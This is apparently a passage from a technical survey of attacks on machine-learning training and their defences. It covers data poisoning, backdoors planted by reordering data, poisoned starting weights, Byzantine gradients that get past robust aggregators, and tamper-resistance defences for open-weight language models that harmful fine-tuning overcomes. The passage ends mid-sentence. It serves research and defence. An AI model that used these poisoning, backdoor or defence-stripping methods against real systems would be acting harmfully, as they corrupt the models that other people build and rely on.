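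τ may still help to rank threats. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it to predict which test images an attacker can most easily get misclassified. They take one gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to give the image the wrong label, and compute τ for the resulting weights. They report that this separates easy targets from hard ones without running any attack. A high τ doesn't guarantee that the image is safe, because another model that mislabels it might have a lower τ.

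Lu and colleagues also let the attacker replace randomly chosen clean examples instead of only adding poisoned ones. Learning theorists study similar adversaries as "malicious noise" when they only add examples and "nasty noise" when they also remove them. At 3% on MNIST, replacing examples made little difference, and logistic regression lost 23.10 points instead of 22.97. An attacker who removed the most useful examples might do more damage.

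### What happens when the images must be valid

In the table's runs, the added images could have pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the added MNIST images to the normal range, the damage fell by roughly half. For logistic regression with 3% added data, it fell from 22.8 points to 11.3. But clipping also made the images harder to filter out. Sever, a defence that discards the training points with the most unusual gradients, reduced the damage from 22.8 points to 12.8 when the images were unclipped, but only from 11.3 to 9.7 when they were clipped.

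The restriction seems to matter even more on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used gradient cancelling as the baseline for a new attack, and let the attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) while keeping every pixel in the valid range. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. The paper attributes the difference from Lu and colleagues' figures to the pixel limits, though the network and training schedule also differed.

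The new attack did far more damage under the same limits, cutting accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. It differentiates through the entire training run to compute how each poisoned pixel and label affects the trained model's loss on separate validation images, then changes them to raise that loss. It does not choose a target model. The calculation needs a training procedure modified to respond smoothly to changes in the data, but the same poisoned images also cut accuracy under a standard procedure from 92.8% to 82.6%. The weak result for gradient cancelling therefore reflects the method rather than a limit on what valid images can do at this budget. Bouaziz and colleagues, who build their poisons by inverting false gradients, report accuracy no better than guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

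### Why retraining may end somewhere else

Gradient cancelling makes the gradient zero at the target parameters, but the victim's training doesn't start there. This hardly matters for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, because the loss is convex. The same holds if the victim keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applies gradient cancelling to such fixed networks and treats it as the strongest threat to them.

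When the victim trains a whole neural network, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has a zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1. Gradient descent with small steps from 0.5 ends at 1, so an attacker who had targeted −1 would gain nothing. Targeting 0 would also fail, because 0 is a local maximum. Lu and colleagues' definition of reachability requires only a zero gradient, and they note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability.

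The experiments only partly answer the objection. The retrained networks were about as inaccurate as the targets when the budget reached τ, but two models with very different weights can make the same number of errors. Every attack also used the same random seed, which makes the comparison between attacks fair but doesn't show how much the damage varies with the starting weights.

The success of other attacks can depend on the model's starting weights. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, which alters training images so that their gradient points in the direction that would make the model mislabel one chosen test image. They tried each attack eight times with different starting weights. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, 17% worked in fewer than 40% of the trials, and the remaining 24% worked in at least 40% of the trials but not all.

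### Aiming at the worst nearby weights

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, try to make poisoned data work wherever retraining ends. An earlier remedy was to design the data against several networks with different starting weights and architectures, but this multiplies the computing cost. Their method, SAPA, uses one network and asks how badly the attack would do if the weights were slightly different:

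1. Train a model on the current poisoned data.
2. Move its weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction that weakens the attack most.
3. Change the poisoned data to make the attack succeed at these shifted weights, then repeat.

If the attack works at the least favourable point nearby, it should also work at the points around it. SAPA can be added to many existing attacks. He, Xu and colleagues added it to gradient matching, altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights, repeating each experiment 50 times. With changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the model gave the chosen test image the attacker's label in 80.1% of runs, compared with 72.9% without SAPA. With changes of up to 8/255, SAPA raised the success rate from 35.4% to 48.4%.

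To ruin the whole model, they started from an attack called Error-Min, which adds to each training image a faint pattern that reveals the image's label. The network learns these patterns and so fails on clean images. The next table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after the attacker altered every training image by up to 8/255. The first four rows use a ResNet-18. In the last two, the victim used a different architecture from the one the attacker prepared for.

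| How the victim trained | Error-Min | Error-Min with SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 21.2 | 10.9 |
| Adam, another common optimiser | 19.7 | 10.4 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat minima | 28.9 | 11.3 |
| Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training images | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| VGG11, an older convolutional network | 35.3 | 20.2 |
| Pre-trained vision transformer | 40.6 | 36.5 |

SAPA increased the damage in every case, although blending the images still gave the victim some protection. The improvement on other architectures is a purely empirical finding, since the search in step 2 covers only small changes to one network's weights. A radius of 0.05 also does not cover the distant minima that make the objection to gradient cancelling serious.

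The attack on overall accuracy also works well only when hardly any clean data is left. When the attacker altered 80% of the images, the ResNet-18 still reached 83.7% accuracy with SAPA and 87.1% without it. When the attacker altered 50%, it reached 90.0% and 93.4%, compared with 94.8% for a clean model. An attacker who contributes 3% of a data set can't expect results close to those in the table. He, Xu and colleagues did not try SAPA with gradient cancelling, so we don't know whether it would help that attack when the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

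### Damage that appears after training

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack with a different aim. The attacker lets training reach a low loss and reasonable accuracy, but makes the model fail later, when its inputs are slightly disturbed. The attack doesn't need retraining to end at a particular bad model, and the victim may see nothing wrong in the usual accuracy checks.

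The attack raises the curvature of the loss with respect to each training image's pixels. If the slope at an image is zero and the curvature is c, a disturbance of size h raises the loss by about ½ch². With h = 0.05, the increase is 0.0125 for a curvature of 10 but 1.25 for a curvature of 1,000, even if the loss on the undisturbed image is the same. SAPA instead concerns how the attack changes with the weights.

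To find the alterations, the attacker alternates between training a model on both the clean and the altered images and, with the model held fixed, adjusting the alterations to lower the loss on the altered images while raising its curvature. Ideally, the attacker would measure curvature as the sum of the squared entries of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Computing H took about 8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, so He, Tian and colleagues instead used the squared length of Hv for one unit vector v. This value can't exceed the full sum and took about 0.008 seconds to compute. They limited the alterations to 3/255 per pixel.

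The results on TinyImageNet matched the attacker's aim. A ResNet-18 reached 72% accuracy with or without the poisoning, but the poisoning shrank the smallest disturbance that could fool it from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%, as measured by DeepFool, a standard method. The attacker had designed the alterations on a different network, VGG16, so the effect did not depend on knowing the victim's architecture.

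On CIFAR-10 the attack was less well hidden:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | With random Gaussian noise | With adversarial changes of 1/255 (FGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, clean training | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| VGG16, poisoned | 75% | 45% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, clean training | 81% | 60% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, poisoned | 76% | 41% | 24% |

FGSM is a quick method that changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The poisoned VGG16 lost 14 points on clean images, which a developer with a trustworthy test set and a known standard of accuracy would notice. That lower starting point explains part of its poor result under noise, but it lost a further 30 points when noise was added, compared with 9 for the clean model.

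These figures come from poisoning the entire training set. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, varies the share of poisoned images for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. With 20% poisoned, accuracy was 88%, but the model was hardly more fragile than a clean one, and by the FGSM measure it was sturdier. At 40%, accuracy was 87% and the smallest disturbance found by DeepFool had fallen from 1.19% to 0.73% of the image's size. Poisoning 40% may be the attacker's best compromise, since it does make the model more fragile and lowers accuracy by only two points, but it still requires control of a large part of the data.

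Training for flat minima gives little protection because it flattens the loss with respect to the weights but doesn't reduce its curvature with respect to the pixels. For the poisoned ResNet-18, it raised the smallest disturbance that FGSM needed only from 0.79% to 0.84%. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed images in the training set, raised it to 1.07%, still below the clean model's 1.62%. The defence by He, Tian and colleagues directly penalises curvature with respect to the pixels. It raised this minimum disturbance to 1.93% but lowered accuracy from 76% to 71%. A developer can detect the problem with less effort by measuring accuracy on both clean and slightly noisy images, and comparing the drop with that of a model trained on data known to be clean.

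## Choosing the starting weights or the order of the data

A large network tends to reach a perfect fit to its training data near its starting weights. An attacker who chooses those weights can therefore lead SGD to a fit that generalises poorly, even when the images are clean and the labels are correct.

### Starting weights that lead to a bad fit

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, prepared the starting weights as follows:

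1. Make R copies of every training image and set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give each copy a random label.
3. Train a network on the copies, from random weights, until it fits every random label or stops improving.
4. Keep the weights, discard the random labels, and train on the original images with their true labels.

Copies of the same image usually get different labels, so the network can fit the labels only by reacting to which pixels are missing. The preparation needs the images but not their true labels.

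Liu and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on four data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the larger CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet), running each of the 16 combinations five times. They used plain SGD without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), a penalty on large weights, or momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next).

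Plain SGD fitted the true labels perfectly in nearly every case, about as quickly from the prepared weights as from random ones, but the prepared weights led to much lower accuracy on new images. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 84.8% from a random start and 56.0% from the prepared one, with 100% training accuracy both times. The drop was as large as 40 points on CIFAR-100 and smaller for DenseNet40. Increasing the number of copies, R, reduced accuracy further, though by less each time, and the computation needed for the preparation grows in proportion to R.

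### Why plain SGD stays close to its start

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, dividing the distance between start and finish by the length of the final weight vector. Plain SGD moved the ResNet18's weights by 0.95 from a random start to fit the true CIFAR-10 labels, but by only 0.21 from the prepared start, changing the bad model just enough to correct its training errors. DenseNet40's weights moved further from their prepared starts, by between 0.35 and 0.54, which may be why it lost less accuracy.

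The starting weights can still affect a model's predictions after training. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x = (1, 0) with the target 1. Since x₂ is zero, the gradient never changes w₂. Gradient descent from the weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), and gradient descent from (0, 5) ends at (1, 5). Both final models fit the example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 1) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 6.

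A penalty on large weights removes this trace. With the settings used for CIFAR-10 (a step size of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005), each step multiplies w₂ by 0.99995, which halves it in about 13,900 steps, or 35 passes through the data. The first stage of training lasted 150 passes.

The next table gives the test accuracy of the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for every combination of the three usual aids to training.

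| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Prepared start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 | 4.0 |
| Weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
| Penalty and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

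Each aid repairs most of the damage, and any two leave a gap of less than one point. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation, meaning anything that favours simpler models, matters throughout training, not only when choosing between models that already fit. On this view, the randomness of SGD contributes less to good predictions than many researchers had thought.

The momentum row complicates that conclusion, because momentum alone removed nearly the whole gap and is not usually thought of as a preference for simple models. At the strength used here, 0.9, momentum makes a constant gradient move the weights up to ten times as far, so larger steps might have worked too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step-size schedule could help plain SGD escape the poor minimum, but they deliberately used standard schedules. The 29-point drop therefore depends on a way of training that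 few developers of image classifiers would choose.

Under the full recipe, the ResNet18 moved a distance of 12.4 times the length of its final weights from the prepared start. This is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones, so most of the movement was shrinkage. The accuracy figures are much better evidence than this distance that the network escaped.

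### Escaping with fresh label noise

Random label flips can also let a network escape poor starting weights, as long as the trainer draws new flips at every step so that their effects on the weights largely cancel over time.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prepared a ResNet18 in the same way. It fit the CIFAR-10 training data perfectly but had only 48% test accuracy. They then continued training without augmentation or a weight penalty, flipping each label at random with probability 0.2, and the network came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start. A second model that generalised poorly, which they had trained using the whole data set at every step, started at 76% test accuracy and recovered fully.

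Ordinary SGD could not have left these points. If a model fits every example exactly under a squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so no random batch changes the weights. With the losses common in classification, the gradients become very small but not zero.

A model that predicts the product of two weights, u·v, shows what label noise changes. If the target is 1, every pair with uv = 1 is a perfect fit, and the total curvature of the squared loss there is u² + v². The pair (2, 0.5) has a curvature of 4.25, and the flattest positive pair, (1, 1), has a curvature of 2. Let r be the prediction minus the noisy label. One step of SGD changes u to u − γrv and v to v − γru, and multiplying out gives

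new (u² − v²) = (1 − γ²r²) × old (u² − v²)

Without noise, r is zero at a perfect fit, so the weights stop changing. With fresh noise of ±0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the gap between u² and v² shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average, so the weights drift towards (1, 1).

Damian and colleagues proved more generally that SGD with label noise, started near a perfect fit, comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where L is the training loss and R measures curvature. For small steps, R is a quarter of the total curvature. The weight λ equals γσ²/B, where γ is the step size, σ the size of the noise and B the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches favour flat minima more strongly.

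Flatness does not guarantee good predictions. In the two-weight model, every perfect fit makes the same prediction, so flatter fits are no better. In the ResNet18, test accuracy rose as curvature fell, but that is a correlation in one network on one data set. The theorem also does not cover a network trained on a fixed set of corrupted labels, for which theorists have proved separate guarantees.

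### Attacks that only change the order

The starting weights are set only once, whereas the order of the data affects every step. SGD relies on random batches because the average gradient over all possible batches equals the gradient of the full training loss. Each batch's gradient has some error, but the errors point in different directions and tend to cancel over many steps. They may not cancel if an attacker chooses the order.

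Take two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the current weights, and let H₁ and H₂ be their matrices of second derivatives. SGD computes the second gradient after the first step has already moved the weights, so the two steps together give approximately

w − γ(g₁ + g₂) + γ²H₂g₁

Swapping the batches changes the last term to γ²H₁g₂. The difference is small for one pair, but an epoch (one pass through the data) of 391 batches contains about 76,000 pairs.

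The running average from the discussion of error floors gives an extreme case. With a step size of 0.1, fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s leave the estimate at about 0.995. The same numbers in the opposite order leave it at about 0.005, and a random order usually leaves it between 0.3 and 0.7.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that harms the training of neural networks by reordering their data. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's weights, but must control some part of the system that delivers the data, such as the disk, the storage software or the code that draws the samples. During the first epoch, the attacker leaves the order unchanged and trains a small stand-in model on the batches that pass through. After that, the attacker ranks the examples by their loss under the stand-in and delivers them in a harmful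 order: lowest loss first, highest loss first, or one of two patterns that alternate between the ends of the ranking.

The table shows the range of test accuracies across the four orders. AG News is a collection of news stories sorted by topic.

| What the attacker changed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Order of whole batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
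| Which examples share a batch | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

Reordering whole batches lowered test accuracy by 11 to 24 points on images and by almost nothing on news stories. The attacked CIFAR-10 networks still reached more than 99% training accuracy, so they too fit the training data almost perfectly but predicted poorly. Regrouping the examples did far more harm, and the last row understates it because each figure comes from the epoch with the lowest test loss, which was always the first, before the attack began. In nearly all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

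Attacking a single epoch could also do lasting damage. Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch, and the worst order, in which every batch contained a single class, set training back for more than 90 epochs. Even reordering whole batches from low to high loss left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100.

Some of this vulnerability may come from the training settings. The CIFAR-10 networks used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1, a hundred times its default, and a search over settings found that the attack works only when the step size is large enough.

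An attacker who may also repeat and omit examples can plant a backdoor using only genuine images. The attacker computes the gradient that images carrying a trigger would produce, tries 300 random batches of clean images, and feeds the model the one whose gradient is closest. With batches of 32 and access to the model's weights, this made a VGG16 give the attacker's label to 91% of test images with a flag-like pattern, although the pattern never appeared in training. A less distinctive trigger of white lines worked on only 34%. Using a stand-in model instead of the real weights lowered the rates to 56% for the flag-like pattern and 18% for the lines.

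### Checking the order

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. For example, the training program could generate the order from a secret seed, request each example by number, and check it against a stored fingerprint. A corrupt disk or storage service could then delay training but not rearrange or replace the data unnoticed.

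This check fails if the attacker controls the random number generator, as NIST warns can happen, but the batches still provide evidence of tampering. The average loss of a random batch of 128 varies about 11 times less than the losses of single examples, so a batch sorted by loss stands out immediately. Counting the classes in each batch would expose the single-class order. Whole batches in a harmful order pass both tests because each was drawn at random, but their losses rise, fall or alternate regularly over the epoch. A developer can look for that pattern by comparing neighbouring batches.

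### Preparing released weights to resist fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune a model's published weights, which means training them further on a new task. To prevent unwanted uses, developers have tried to publish weights that are a bad starting point for some tasks, such as producing sexual images, so that fine-tuning for those tasks ends at a poor solution while other tasks remain possible.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, the defender simulates up to 50 steps of fine-tuning on the forbidden task, with varied step sizes and batch sizes, and changes the original weights so that the simulated attacker does worse. In the second, the defender trains on the permitted task to preserve the model's normal abilities.

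Maximising the usual loss on the forbidden task makes this process unstable, because the gradient grows as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss shrinks as p approaches zero, so the weights can settle.

They tested the method on a network trained to recognise ten easy classes of photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the forbidden task. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the unprotected network reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and the protected one 15.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training from random weights did better than fine-tuning the protected network, reaching 62.7%. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

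Deng and colleagues' longer runs suggest that the protected weights were on a plateau, rather than in a local optimum that is hard to escape, as they describe it. Accuracy stayed near 10% with two momentum-based optimisers but began to rise with three that adapt their step sizes. Adaptive optimisers can still move on a plateau because they enlarge their steps when gradients are small. Another 30 epochs brought accuracy to 78.8% with Adadelta, 75.6% with Adam and an average of 49.8% with Adagrad, whose results varied enormously between runs. Adadelta and Adam ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, though they needed about ten times as many epochs.

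Defenders face a harder problem than an attacker who prepares bad starting weights. The victims in Liu and colleagues' experiments stopped because their training loss was already near zero. Someone fine-tuning a protected model sees a high loss and has reason to continue, so the defender needs a point with high training loss that SGD can't leave. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue that such points are rare in deep networks and may not exist, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that noise can let an optimiser escape them anyway.

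### Slowing fine-tuning down

Later defences mostly aim to make fine-tuning slow. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) defined the goal for linear models using the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Their defence makes κ large for the forbidden task, and they also tested it on deep networks.

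For example, the loss ½(100u² + v²) has κ = 100. Gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 0.02, and a step size of 0.01 reduces v by only 1% per step. If κ were a million and the step size were scaled down in proportion, halving v would take about 690,000 steps.

But a large κ doesn't guarantee slow progress. From u = v = 1, a single step of size 0.01 removes 99% of the loss, because nearly all of it lay in the steep direction. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and show that the gradient on the forbidden task must also be small. Their method, BECON, increases an estimate of κ and also creates a plateau by penalising any fall in that task's loss after one simulated step.

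In one test, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on arithmetic problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then measured how often it gave harmful replies to malicious prompts. The plateau term provided most of the protection. The rate of harmful replies was 23.9% without protection, 20.1% with the curvature terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone and 3.7% with both.

The next table shows the same measure, in per cent, when the attacker trains only on harmful examples. RepNoise is designed to turn the model's internal response to harmful text into noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks.

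| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |

BECON gives excellent protection for ten epochs but little by epoch fifty. Nguyen and colleagues say that it slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON also lowered accuracy on two of four general tests by about four points.

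### Whether the protection lasts

Longer training weakens other defences in the same way. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences and tested six on four language models. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three step sizes, and scored its replies from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone with a harmful request. Fine-tuning raised the score in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. With Llama-3.1 at the largest step size, every protected model finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

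The count of 72 out of 72 includes some very small rises, the smallest being 0.022. One defence, VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing even when its weights shift slightly, kept the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model initially scored 0.43 on general ability tests, compared with 0.66 for the unprotected Zephyr, so some of the loss in ability came before any attack. Each run used a single random seed, and nobody knows whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

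Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences against ordinary fine-tuning with varied step sizes, and all ten failed. Their method, SpecDef, raises curvature without changing the model's outputs. In the model that predicts u·v, replacing (1, 1) with (1,000, 0.001) leaves the prediction at 1 but raises the curvature from 2 to a million, so training diverges at any normal step size. SpecDef does something similar to selected layers of a network, and with a large enough factor it made fine-tuning collapse at every step size they tried. It also obstructs permitted fine-tuning, because the higher curvature isn't specific to one task.

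They also proved a limit on defences that work by slowing convergence. An attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training with resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of defence, so one of those might still last.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) finds that successfully removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights does not guarantee that an attacker will need many updates to recover the behaviour. The order of training can weaken an example's effect on behaviour while all its information remains in the weights. The paper also easily gave a model trained on unfiltered data the apparent resistance of one trained on filtered data, just by changing how the weights represent the same model. Slow recovery under fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence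 that the knowledge is gone.

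## Sending false gradients in distributed training

An attacker who poisons or reorders data can affect the gradients only indirectly, because other people's machines still compute them correctly. In distributed training, an attacker who controls a machine that computes part of the gradient can send a false value instead.

Large models train on many machines at once. Usually, a server stores the weights and a group of workers stores the data. At each step, the server sends out the current weights, each worker returns a gradient computed on a batch of its own data, and the server averages the gradients and takes one SGD step. Theorists usually assume that Byzantine workers are a minority but can send anything, read everyone else's messages, act together and change from step to step.

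### Why one worker can control an average

Suppose the n − 1 honest workers send gradients that add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be some vector u. The attacker sends nu − S, and the server computes

(S + nu − S)/n = u

If nine honest workers each send a gradient of 1 and one attacker wants the average of all ten to be −1, the attacker sends −10 − 9 = −19. The server then takes a step of the usual length in the wrong direction.

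A value of −19 among nine values of 1 is easy to notice, and robust aggregators rely on this. Three of the best known work as follows, with b for the largest number of Byzantine workers the server expects:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values separately for each weight.
- The trimmed mean, in its simplest form, drops the b largest and b smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.
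- Krum adds up the squared distances from each vector to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the vector with the smallest total.

If five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −19, the average is −2.94, but all three robust rules return 1.0.

Krum is weak when gradients have many coordinates, because an attacker can change one coordinate in a million by a large amount without adding much to the total distance. A later rule, Bulyan, therefore runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2b vectors and then takes their trimmed mean. It tolerates slightly less than a quarter of the workers being Byzantine, whereas the other rules aim to tolerate almost half.

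### Hiding within the honest spread

These rules treat a large deviation as the mark of an attack. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small deviations can do serious damage if they all point the same way. Honest workers disagree because they draw different examples. For each weight j, let μⱼ be the mean of the honest values and σⱼ their standard deviation. Every attacker then sends

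μⱼ + z·σⱼ

with the same small z for every weight. The attackers can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from what their own machines would honestly have sent, so they don't need to see anyone else's messages. (In these experiments the workers trained briefly and sent back weights instead of gradients, but the attack is the same.)

To control a median, the attackers need enough honest workers further out than themselves to form a majority with them. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, a majority is 26, so they need two. In a normal distribution, 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so Baruch and colleagues set z at 1.75. This is a little high, because only the 26 honest workers can lie further out, and counting only those gives a z of about 1.4.

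Krum fails for a different reason. If honest vectors have d independent coordinates with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ², while the squared distance from the attackers' vector to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². For any z up to 1, the attackers' vector is therefore at least as close to the honest vectors as they are to each other. It also has identical copies at distance zero, so Krum is likely to choose it.

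Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them attackers, and z = 1. They report the damage as percentage drops in accuracy, including one of 66%. These drops must be relative to the clean accuracy of 59.6%, since a model can't lose more points than it had.

| Rule used by the server | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
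| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best against small shifts. If ten of 51 workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations, while the median of normally distributed values moves by about 0.3. A server still can't go back to averaging, because a single attacker sending extreme values could then control the model.

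The attackers in this test were too few to control the median. For ten attackers out of 51, the formula gives a z of only about 0.5. The damage seems to come from a modest pull in the same direction at every step, to which the small network was very sensitive. When Baruch and colleagues shifted all the workers by half a standard deviation, with no defence, accuracy fell to 28.4%.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within the range of changes that the robust rules tolerate. When 24% of workers were attackers and changes were limited to 0.2 standard deviations, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images carrying a bright patch under each of the three robust rules. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to eight points.

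### Reversing the direction of the step

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack on the direction of the step. Earlier guarantees limited how far the server's combined gradient could be from the mean of the honest workers' gradients. But a small step lowers the loss only if the combined gradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Near a minimum the true gradient is small, so the combined gradient can be close to it and still point the opposite way, as −0.01 is close to 0.01 but has the opposite sign.

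In inner product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the honest mean. If b of the n workers are Byzantine, the plain average of all the gradients is the honest mean multiplied by (n − b − εb)/n. This factor is negative once ε exceeds (n − b)/b, which is about 1.08 with 12 attackers among 25 workers.

A large ε suits an attack on the median. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1. Two attackers who send −4 and −2 make −0.1 the median, so the server moves the wrong way even though an honest worker sent that value. Xie and colleagues proved that this must eventually happen when the attackers are just short of half. In expectation, the median takes the wrong sign for every weight once each component of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − b − 1), where σ is the smallest standard deviation, across all weights, of the values an honest worker sends. With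 n = 25 workers, of which b = 12 are attackers, this threshold is 0.29σ. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum but the noise from random batches remains, so the median becomes a weaker defence.

A small ε works against Krum. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum adds the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours and chooses the value with the lowest total. Each attacker has two neighbours at distance zero and a total of 0.0244, while the best honest total is 0.0304, so Krum chooses −0.1.

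Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and began the attack after training had made some progress. With 12 attackers, the median failed at ε = 10 and ε = 0.1, and training stalled even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10. An attacker who chose 0.1 would have beaten either rule without knowing which one the server used. Their theorem for Krum requires more than 880 honest workers at ε = 0.1, but the attack succeeded with 14, so the theorem's condition is far stricter than necessary.

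These results also explain why earlier tests had looked reassuring. The tests of Krum included a reversed gradient, but a very long one. Those of the median used workers with false labels, whose gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled out. However, both 2019 papers used small networks, and Xie and colleagues gave the attackers nearly half of the workers.

### What every aggregator must get wrong

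Both attacks use the disagreement among honest workers as cover. Theorists have since worked out how much error this disagreement makes unavoidable. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, build on a standard measure called (b, κ)-robustness. Take any n vectors and any n − b of them, and let x̄ be the mean of those n − b. An aggregator A is (b, κ)-robust if

‖A − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the chosen n − b vectors)

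The condition must hold for every choice of n − b vectors, because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. A smaller κ means a better aggregator. (This κ has nothing to do with the condition number of a loss, which often has the same symbol.)

No aggregator can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). For example, suppose n = 20 and b = 4, and 16 workers send 0 while four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their average squared distance from their mean is zero, so the server must output exactly 0. But the honest workers could instead be the four that sent 1 and twelve of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 1/4, and their average squared distance from it is 3/16. The output of 0 has a squared error of 1/16, so κ must be at least 1/3.

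In the same example, the defence causes error even when nobody attacks. If all 20 workers are honest, the true mean is 0.2, but the server must still output 0. The squared error is 0.04, which is 1/4 of the average squared distance of 0.16.

Practical rules have weaker guarantees than the limit of 1/3. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists formulas for the κ that each rule guarantees. For 20 workers and four attackers, these give 1 for a rule that limits the pull of distant vectors, 6 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) and 18 for Krum. The guarantee for Krum stays at 6 or more even as the number of attackers falls to zero. This makes sense because Krum returns a single worker's vector, which is about as far from the mean as any honest worker's.

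### Different data and noisy batches

Honest workers disagree for two reasons. Random batches make their gradients noisy, and their data may differ systematically, as when hospitals treat different patients. The systematic part is heterogeneity. Let f be the average loss of the honest workers and fᵢ the loss of worker i, both without batch noise. The data are (G, B)-bounded if, at all weights,

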